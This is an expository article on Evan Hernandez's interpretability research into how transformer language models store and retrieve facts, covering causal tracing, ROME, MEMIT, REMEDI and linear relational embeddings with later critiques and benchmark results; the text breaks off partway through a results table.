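# Evan Hernandez's work in the debate over how language models store facts and how to edit them

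## ROME, MEMIT and the dispute over whether a fact's location says where to edit it

Evan Hernandez is a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis, *Automated Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (2024), at MIT, where he worked with Jacob Andreas. He was first author of REMEDI, a method that changes a fact by altering a language model's activations while it runs. He was also co-first author of a study of linear relational embeddings, which use one linear formula to approximate how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it.

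Both projects study how language models hold facts and how people can change them. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns a lot of information about the world in training, some of it wrong or out of date, and retraining the whole network to fix one item is expensive. Knowledge editing attempts to change a single fact without changing anything else. It raises four questions that are easy to confuse: which weights write a fact into the model's computation, which internal state then carries it, what computation reads it out, and what indicates to the model which fact the text requires. The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022 and mainly address the first two. MIT CSAIL lists two of their creators, Kevin Meng and David Bau, among Hernandez's co-authors on the linear relational study.

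### A fact inside a transformer

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019. The vector for token i after layer l is a hidden state, h(i, l). Every layer adds two contributions to it:

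h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from the MLP layer, which works on each token's state separately. Its first matrix expands the state (from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL), a nonlinear function follows, and a second matrix, W, reduces the result to the original size. ROME and MEMIT change W.

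The model reads its prediction from the final state of the last token, here "downtown". That word alone doesn't identify Seattle, so the network has to connect the Space Needle with Seattle somewhere and move the result to the end of the prompt. Since tokens draw only on what precedes them, the words "is in downtown" cannot affect the state at "le".

### Causal tracing

Localization means finding which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a localization method for facts that runs the model on the same prompt three times.

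In the clean run, the experimenters give the model the intact prompt and save every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, at three times their normal spread, so that the model can no longer identify the subject. In the restored run, they use the same noise but put back the saved clean state at one token and one layer, then let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the noise had destroyed. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

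Meng and Bau's group did this for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring late-layer states at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The group also discovered a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the single hidden state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

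To find out which component was responsible, the group restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6% for MLP layers and 1.6% for attention. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP layer's output had a negligible effect. The method in this form cannot identify a single layer, as *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out.

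In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring a hidden state. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while the effect of restoring one in the higher layers hardly changed. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. They concluded that the middle MLP layers receive an encoding of the subject and output remembered properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

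### ROME: one fact, one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) started as a test of that account. It treats the matrix W as a memory that takes a key vector and returns a value vector. An editor might, for example, want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

The key k* stands for the subject. To compute it, the editor feeds the model "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the inputs to W at the subject's last token.

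The value v* represents the new fact. Before changing any weights, ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that, when substituted for the MLP layer's output at that token, makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the objective penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing.

The last step writes the pair into W. The new matrix Ŵ must satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly and otherwise disturb the old keys K and their values V as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtract the first equation from the second, write C for KKᵀ, and the update follows:

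Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Nobody has a list of the old keys, so the group estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. Suppose the edit must make k* = (1,0) return v* = (0,1). The current output for k* is (1,0), so the error is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1,1). Multiplying the column Λ by the row (1,0) gives a matrix with rows (−1,0) and (1,0), and adding the identity gives Ŵ, with rows (0,0) and (1,1). The key (1,0) now returns (0,1), as required, and the key (0,1) still returns (0,1). But the key (1,1), which overlaps with k*, used to return (1,1) and now returns (0,2). Similarly, an edit to the Space Needle doesn't affect subjects whose keys have nothing in common with its key, but it may change the output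 for subjects that resemble it.

Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, to catch this. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement to which the model gives low probability. The records also include rewordings of the prompt, and similar subjects for which the model's answer should not change. After the Paris edit, the model should also answer Paris to a reworded question about the Space Needle, but still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false object more probable than the true one for 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rewordings. The model was right about similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts but lowered accuracy on similar subjects to 40.4%.

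The group then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to rewordings best around layer 18, close to the region identified by tracing. The group took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts, several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to large batches of edits. ROME optimizes a new MLP output at one layer, whereas MEMIT first optimizes a change δ to the subject's hidden state at the end of a range of layers, so that the model produces the new object. It then spreads δ over the weights across the range, which is layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The weights of layer 3 account for a sixth of the change, those of layer 4 for a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The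 procedure recomputes the activations after each layer is edited, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

MEMIT also relaxes ROME's requirement that each new key return its value exactly. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts together, which gives one formula for a batch of any size. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that the two methods otherwise have the same objective. When they confined both methods to a single layer of GPT-J and edited one fact at a time, both scored 92.34 overall. Spreading the change over several layers is a separate technique that either method can use. It helps with large batches, though they still successfully made 4,096 edits at once in one layer of GPT-J.

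MEMIT handled far more edits than ROME. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The model then gave the right answer for 96.7% of them when edited with MEMIT, but for only 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits, which was worse than the 26.4% it had scored before any editing. ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time, and on CounterFact it began to fail at 32 edits. However, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes how repeated batches of MEMIT edits make unrelated behaviour drift, until the model begins to lose its earlier knowledge.

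### The missing correlation

The designers of ROME and MEMIT used causal tracing to decide where to apply their edits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the methods' success does not show that tracing finds the right place to edit.

Hase and his colleagues had not planned to check the claim that a fact's location shows where to edit it. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase recalled that the tracing results replicated well, except that about 20% of the facts seemed to sit in later layers than the ROME account suggested. Editing early layers worked better for both groups of facts, although editing later layers for that 20% had looked like an easy improvement.

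The group took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and applied ROME to each at nine layers. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored MLP outputs around that layer. The rewrite score was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

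A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained nearly all the variation in edit success (R² = 0.947), and adding the tracing effect raised R² only to 0.948.

The 0.947 needs some caution because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last. Much of what "layer" explains is therefore probably the collapse at layer 28, and at the other layers almost every edit succeeds, which leaves little for tracing to predict. The group's further experiments largely resolve this concern. They changed the editing task in four ways, each of which might suit tracing better than inserting a falsehood does. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the standard task is to make the model answer "Sweden". In tracing reversal, the target is whatever the model answered when noise hid the subject. Fact erasure lowers the probability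 of "Spain", and fact amplification raises it. Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject, which is almost exactly the setup of causal tracing.

The group ran these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Layer choice now explained 58.5% of the variation in results on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2%. The clearest link appeared in fact forcing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

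The original layer-by-layer comparison looked strong because it compared averages. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects and edit success both peak in the early-to-middle layers. These peaks can both occur even if the layer where tracing locates a particular fact has no relation to the layer where an edit to that fact works best.

### What the result means for localization

Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer can store any fact had left some room for this outcome. If so, a trace shows where training happened to put a fact, and an editor can write the replacement into another layer in the range. Hase and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up gradually in the hidden state across layers, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

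But the conjecture covered only the middle layers, and ROME succeeded in GPT-J at layer 1 and at layer 25 of 28. Hase's group also raise a difficulty with the explanation. Later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters. Meng's group had cited evidence that swapping transformer layers can have little effect. On AXRP, Hase discussed an experiment of this kind on BERT, an older language model, in which swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points and swapping the first with the last lowered it by about 30. He considered even the smaller loss substantial, and called the residual picture speculative.

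The result does more to weaken the use of editing as proof of where facts are stored. Meng's group had cited successful edits to the middle MLP layers as evidence that facts are stored there. If edits also succeed where tracing finds nothing, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about model behaviour more generally. They found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations could match the effect of aligning the full model.

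Hase and colleagues do credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best on average. They argue that finding which hidden states carry a fact while the model runs is a different problem from choosing which weights to change so that the model expresses a different fact. This seems the right reading of the evidence, and the two groups disagree less than the title of the 2023 paper suggests (its acknowledgements thank Meng and Bau for discussing the conclusions). The experiments covered short English prompts and two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Hase still expects that a better causal understanding of these networks will eventually help people edit them.

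### Newer models

Later work has found the early site again. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In the diffusion models, the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

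For single facts, the layer that the trace identifies can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the trace identified layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are a handful of examples, but a method meant to locate a fact should not give different layers when the same fact is worded differently.

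In practice, many researchers still use causal tracing, but they average the results over many facts to choose one range of layers per model. *Moir* (2026) selects seven adjacent layers this way in each of six models, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B after also running MEMIT on eight candidate ranges. Hase's fact-by-fact result is compatible with this practice. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested the separate question of whether the averaged trace picks a good layer. Using a variant of ROME, they edited each fact at every layer to find its best one, then compared the outcome with using a single fixed layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the fixed layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact, and both scored 100% in Gemma3-12B. On WikiBio, a harder set of biographical texts, the best fixed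 layer in GPT-2 XL scored 82.6%, and the layer that causal tracing recommended scored 68.9%.

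## REMEDI: changing a fact in the model's activations instead of its weights

Editing a model's weights changes what it learned in training, but is less useful when the model mishandles information in its prompt. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) gave GPT-J a sentence about Anita, whose legal office serves the lower Eastern Shore, followed by the words "Anita has the occupation of". GPT-J continued with "a Licensed Practical Nurse", and then added that she had been practising law for over 30 years. GPT-J had no stored fact about this Anita to correct, and it failed to use the information in the prompt.

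Their method, REMEDI (from "representation mediation"), can address this kind of mistake as well as errors in background knowledge. It makes a representation edit, altering one hidden state while the model runs and leaving the weights unchanged. It therefore deals with which state carries a fact and doesn't require knowing which weights put it there.

### From a sentence to a vector

Suppose an editor wants GPT-J to treat John as an oboist. The model first reads a sentence such as "John plays the oboe", and REMEDI averages the hidden states of the words after the name. This average is h_attr, the model's encoding of the attribute. REMEDI then takes h_entity, the hidden state at the last token of "John" in the prompt the editor cares about, and computes a replacement for it:

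z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

The matrix W (unrelated to the MLP matrix that ROME rewrites) and the vector b are learned in advance. They translate from the way the model encodes the phrase "plays the oboe" to the way it encodes a person who plays the oboe. The editor replaces h_entity with z at a single layer, and the later layers compute as usual.

REMEDI trains W and b on what the edit does to the model's output. Another way to find them is to train a classifier, or probe, that predicts from the two states whether the subject has the attribute. But a probe may pick up information that no later layer uses, and strengthening that information would not change the text the model produces.

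Each training example has a prompt ("John went to work at"), an attribute ("plays the oboe") and a target ("the concert hall"). Gradient descent adjusts W and b, with the language model itself frozen, to minimize

L = L_tgt + λ₁L_prior + λ₂L_KL

L_tgt is the negative log probability of the target after the edit, so it falls as "the concert hall" becomes more likely. L_prior is the log probability of the model's old answer. It matters for famous subjects, because making Arizona more likely as the site of London Bridge doesn't by itself remove London as an answer. L_KL measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions at the tokens between the subject and the answer. Without this penalty, training could produce an edit that makes the model output "the concert hall" after every word. For people identified only by a first name, the group set λ₁ to zero, since there is no old answer to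 remove.

The added vector, W h_attr + b, does not depend on h_entity, so "plays the oboe" adds the same vector to John's state as to anyone else's, apart from small differences due to the name in the attribute sentence.

### Occupations and false facts in GPT-J

For the first experiment, Hernandez and colleagues took sentences from a large set of short professional biographies, reduced each person to a first name, and asked GPT-J to rank 28 occupations. They skipped the opening sentence of each biography because it often states the job outright. With the biography in the prompt, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first 55% of the time. REMEDI raised this to 71%, using only the same sentence to compute h_attr. When the prompt contained just the name, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5%, close to chance, to 66%, so the vector can replace the text in the prompt. The group had trained the editor only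 on prompts without biographies, so the improvement on prompts with them shows that it also works in a setting it was not trained for.

The comparison somewhat favors REMEDI because its editor was trained on 5,000 biographies labelled with occupations, while GPT-J on its own had only the prompt. Part of the gain may come from W having learned which phrases go with which jobs. The gain also depends on the model. Llama-2-13b scored 71% with the prompt alone and 72% with REMEDI.

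The second experiment used CounterFact, where the edit has to override something the model learned in training. The group compared REMEDI with ROME, fine-tuning, and stating the new fact at the start of the prompt.

| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prefix | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
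| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |

Efficacy is how often the new object becomes more probable than the old one. Consistency compares the model's text with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new attribute. Essence compares the model's descriptions of the subject before and after the edit to check, for example, that the model still describes London Bridge as a bridge.

REMEDI gets a perfect 100 on the neighbourhood score, which measures whether an edit leaves similar subjects alone, because it changes activations only at the named subject's token. A prompt about a different bridge therefore runs through an unmodified model. A text prefix gets 100 for the same reason. ROME's 79.1 may look worse than it is. Hernandez and colleagues describe the missing 21 points as facts about related subjects that ROME changed, but they also say they follow Meng and colleagues' scoring,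 under which the unedited GPT-2 XL reached only 78.1. If the 79.1 comes from that scoring, many of those errors were there before the edit.

REMEDI enforces the new fact far more reliably than the prefix but preserves less of the original subject. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since the prefix has no effect a fifth of the time and leaves the subject intact in those cases. When the group edited Leonhard Euler to work in opera, GPT-J gave a coherent description of a composer born in Venice who had studied in Rome. Other edits failed altogether. GPT-J described Wiener schnitzel "from Japan" as an anime series, and an edit making Munich the twin city of London produced "London is a city in Munich, Germany".

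The Venetian Euler example suggests that an edit also changes related attributes, and a third experiment tested this on ordinary nouns. If REMEDI edits an olive to be "made of metal", for example, GPT-J should also assign a higher probability to the olive being shiny. Across many such pairs, the probability of features that people associate with the added one rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when a text prefix was used instead, while the probability of unrelated features hardly changed.

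### Using the vectors to predict errors

If W h_attr + b resembles the model's own encoding of a fact, a subject's unedited hidden state should already point in that direction when the model encodes the fact. Hernandez and colleagues used this idea to predict the model's errors. They computed one vector for "is located in London" and another for "is located in Arizona", and took the dot product of each with the hidden state of "London Bridge". If the wrong attribute had the higher dot product, they predicted that the model would answer wrongly.

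The detector was only slightly better than chance. The group measured it with φ, a correlation between predicted and actual errors that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. REMEDI scored 0.26 for errors of background knowledge and 0.24 for cases where GPT-J ignored a fact stated in the prompt. A probe trained on true facts scored 0.21 and 0.18, and a supervised model trained on examples of GPT-J's successes and failures scored 0.93 in both settings. The REMEDI detector also needs the right attribute and a wrong one to compare it with, which may not be available in practice.

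The group had trained the CounterFact editor on prompts without context, yet its vectors predicted failures to use context about as well as failures of background knowledge. They inferred from this, and from the success of the occupation edits in both settings, that the model encodes learned facts and facts from the prompt in a common way.

The detection results only weakly support this, since φ for errors in context was just 0.01 in GPT-2 XL and 0.07 in Llama-2-13b. The editing results are stronger, but they show that later layers respond to the added vector whether or not a biography is present. GPT-J could respond to such a vector and still handle a real biography differently. For instance, attention heads at the end of the prompt could take information directly from the biography's words.

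### The step REMEDI shares with MEMIT

Hernandez and colleagues contrast REMEDI with weight editing in general. But REMEDI and MEMIT begin in much the same way, though neither method's paper makes this comparison. Meng and colleagues compute a change δ to the subject's hidden state, which plays the same role as W h_attr + b in REMEDI. This change is a representation edit until MEMIT writes it into the weights.

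The methods differ in how they obtain the vector. MEMIT runs a separate optimization for every fact, so 10,000 facts require 10,000 optimizations, but it needs no examples besides the facts themselves. REMEDI is first trained on 5,000 suitable examples, then gets the vector for a new attribute by running one sentence through the model. This works even for attributes that did not appear in training, with an efficacy of 95.5% on CounterFact, compared with 99.5% for attributes that did.

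REMEDI discards the changed state when the run ends, while MEMIT makes its change permanent. In principle, an editor could use MEMIT's second step to write REMEDI's vectors into the weights, though neither paper tries this.

### Permanent and temporary edits

A weight edit needs no upkeep, users don't have to know about it, and it doesn't slow the model's answers. With REMEDI, somebody has to store the vector, recognize each mention of the subject and intervene at the right token. But REMEDI's edits are temporary, so they cannot accumulate, and later research has found that accumulated weight edits seriously harm the model.

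Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied CounterFact edits to GPT-J one after another. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits, and with ROME its scores on ordinary language tasks slipped too. Then it broke down, after between 100 and 1,000 edits with ROME and about 1,400 with MEMIT. With ROME, single "disabling" edits caused the breakdown, and they ruined the model even when applied first. These edits moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did.

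The sudden collapse was partly a software problem. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced it to the original implementation of the method, and a rewritten version made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without a collapse. The disabling edits are therefore weak evidence of a flaw in rank-one editing itself, but the gradual losses need another explanation.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with facts such as which entity lies two places clockwise from another. After training, the hidden states of the entities also formed a ring. A ROME edit that moved an entity's neighbour by one place lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on facts that should have stayed the same. Moving it by two places lowered accuracy by 66.7 points and visibly broke up the ring. The group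 saw a milder version of this effect in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to insert wrong answers about the order of the months. The further the inserted answers were from the truth, the more the ring of months deformed and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

This suggests that the damage comes from the entities' shared geometry, since changing the weights for one entity also moves the representations of others that depend on those weights. A REMEDI edit can also change a state a lot, as the anime schnitzel example shows, but it affects only that state during that run.

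Work on repeated weight edits has since made progress. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, started from the observation that Llama-3-8B tolerates 10,000 edits made as one batch, but fails after about 2,000 made singly, whether with MEMIT or with AlphaEdit, a later method that confines changes to directions the old keys do not use. They showed that single edits can match the batch exactly if the method keeps two running sums. In the notation used above for ROME, with W₀ for the original weights, the batch solution after j edits is

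W_j = W₀ + B_j A_j⁻¹

Here A_j is the sum of kkᵀ over all the new keys, plus the matrix C for the old ones. B_j is the sum of rkᵀ over the new keys, where r = v − W₀k is the error the original weights make on the new fact. Two constants, omitted here, weight new facts against old. The next edit adds one term to each sum. Older methods measure the error against weights that earlier edits have already changed, and the edited matrix keeps growing.

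With this correction, MEMIT's success rate on Qwen3-8B was still 91.3% after 10,000 single CounterFact edits. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But the edited model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded prompts and preserved its original output for only 8.8% of unrelated ones. Both figures were already low after 1,000 edits (54.4% and 11.3%), so Liu and colleagues have largely solved the problem of accumulation but not the older problem of precision.

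Weight editing does worse in tests that resemble actual use. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models answer freely and had another model grade the answers. After a long series of edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B got 69.5% of the edited facts right, but only 8.6% of questions that required reasoning from those facts. A simple retrieval system, which stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, beat every weight-editing method but took longer to answer. In a model trained to reason at length, Ren and colleagues found that an edit could produce the right next word, but the model could then return to the old fact as it reasoned.

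Changing weights does not have to give such shallow results. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. When the false fact was given in a prompt, the model applied it well to related tasks but tended to drop it when challenged. After fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, the model often passed both kinds of test, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Fine-tuning also changes the weights permanently, but it spreads the change through the network instead of targeting a chosen site.

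None of these studies tested REMEDI. Retrieval now looks like the better temporary method for keeping a model up to date, because it needs no access to hidden states and no training set for an editor. REMEDI's advantage over stating a fact in the prompt came from models that failed to use information in their prompts, and Hernandez and colleagues already noted that GPT-4 handled most of their prompts without help. REMEDI will probably be of more lasting value as an experiment on how models represent facts.

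### What a successful edit proves

REMEDI's results don't point to one place in the network where facts are stored. The group trained an editor for every layer of GPT-J and kept the layer that worked best, which was layer 12 for occupations and layer 1 for CounterFact. Early layers were clearly better for CounterFact, and the group suggest that an edit has to come early to override what the model learned in training. For occupations, early and middle layers did about equally well. Hase and colleagues had found that the site of a weight edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, and these results give no reason to think that the site of a representation edit is better evidence.

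Wang and Veitch tested the general question directly. They started with an existing method that makes a model answer more truthfully by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. To choose the heads, the method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones, and keeps the 16 with the most accurate probes. It computes each vector from the average difference between true and false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, editing these 16 heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

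Wang and Veitch then replaced the averaged vectors with edits trained to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, acting only through the selected heads. Editing the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as training across the full model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five also matched the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads had stood out earlier because the averaged vectors were poor edits and came from the same activations used to choose those heads.

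REMEDI's edits are optimized, since gradient descent trained W and b to change the output. By this argument, then, its success at layer 1 is not evidence that GPT-J stores facts there. Hernandez and colleagues never say that it does. They claim that their vectors match the way the model encodes a fact in the subject's hidden state, and this claim is only partly vulnerable to the argument. An optimized vector could change the output by overwhelming the later layers, without resembling anything the model normally produces. This is a real possibility for the CounterFact vectors, which are many times larger than the states they modify. Hernandez and colleagues reply that a large state may be necessary to attract attention from later layers, and that the normal size of these states varies widely between kinds of text.

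The detector is better evidence for the encoding claim than the edits are, because it reads unmodified states, but its scores are low. The shiny metal olives also support the claim, since a vector that merely forced out one word would not be expected to raise the probability of related features. The group varied the layer but always edited the subject's token. A useful control, comparable to Wang and Veitch's random heads, would have been to train the same editor on another word of the prompt. If those edits worked equally well, there would be no special reason to think that the subject's hidden state carries the fact.

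## Linear relational embeddings: how a model reads a fact out of its subject

Causal tracing, ROME and REMEDI all deal with where a model holds a fact, whether in its weights or in the subject's hidden state. Earlier researchers, including Hase's group, had studied where relational information sits but had not described the computation that retrieves it. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Hernandez, his co-first author Arnab Sen Sharma, Wattenberg and colleagues, examines that computation. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for example, a model has to get from its state for Miles Davis to "trumpet" rather than "Illinois", where he was born. Hernandez and his colleagues found that a single linear formula approximates this whole step for many relations, but they could find no such formula for others.

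### Enrichment and extraction

The group built on an account of recall that Geva, Bastings and colleagues had worked out a few months earlier, prompted partly by Hase's finding. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), they studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly.

They first stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject in a band of neighbouring layers. The probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

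To see what the subject's state contains by then, Geva's group passed it through the model's output layer, which turns a state into a ranked list of tokens. The list for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. On average, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the group set the outputs of early MLP layers to zero, and by less than 30% when they did the same to attention. In this process, which the group calls enrichment, early MLP layers add many attributes to the subject's state, most of which the prompt doesn't ask for.

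Attention then usually extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. This involves more than copying, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own list of tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) later divided the extracting heads into those that attend mostly to the subject, those that attend mostly to the relation, and those that attend to both. It found that the outputs of all three types add up to the answer.

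### Approximating the model with a tangent

Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and o the final-layer state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the object. Everything the model does in between is a function o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. F runs through many layers and is far from linear in general. But near any particular subject s₀, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

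F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes. For a function of one variable, W would be the slope of the tangent line.

Any smooth function is approximately linear near a given point. Hernandez's group had the much stronger hypothesis that F is close to linear across all the subjects of a relation, so that linear approximations computed for a few musicians would predict the instruments other musicians play. They computed W and b for eight subjects and averaged the results. Each prompt began with the other seven examples to show what kind of answer to give.

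The averaged W underestimates how much o changes. Layer normalization, which rescales states inside the network, makes their size hard to predict, and in four relations the group checked, the true change between two subjects was about 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The name linear relational embedding (LRE) comes from a 2001 proposal by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton to represent relations as matrices. For GPT-J, the group set β to 2.25 for every relation. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same first token. It averaged 59% with this value of β and 43% without the correction.

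### Miles Davis and Cat Stevens

An LRE could match the model's answers without capturing anything the model uses. The group therefore added a causality test, running the formula backwards to find a change to the subject's state that would make the model give a different answer.

Suppose they want GPT-J to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They run the prompt for Miles Davis, which gives the states s and o, and then for the guitarist Cat Stevens, which gives s′ and o′. If the LRE holds for both, then o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes b:

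o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for s′ − s gives the change that should turn Davis's state into something like Stevens's. The group dropped the factor 1/β, since larger edits worked better, and used

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a pseudoinverse that keeps only the directions W stretches most, 198 of 4,096 for this relation. An exact inverse would also divide by the tiny stretch factors of the other directions, which would swamp Δs with noise. After the group added Δs to Davis's state, GPT-J completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". An edit counts as a success if the new object's first token becomes the model's top prediction, which happened 81% of the time in GPT-J, averaged over relations.

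This is a representation edit like REMEDI's, but it needs no trained editor. Wang and Veitch's warning about optimized edits still applies to some extent. W is the derivative of the model's output with respect to s, so Δs resembles the step an optimizer would take to push the output towards "guitar". Such a step might work even if W described normal recall poorly. However, W is computed from eight example subjects rather than optimized for Miles Davis. The group also compared their edits with replacing s by s′, the other subject's real state. The two kinds of edit succeeded and failed at much the same layers, as one would expect if s + Δs is a good approximation of s′.

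### Results on 47 relations

The group collected 47 relations with about 11,000 examples, including capitals, CEOs, past tenses and gender stereotypes. They tested each LRE only on subjects for which the model gives the right answer. The table shows some of the scores for GPT-J, in per cent, and the number of different objects in the dataset.

| Relation | Objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
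| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
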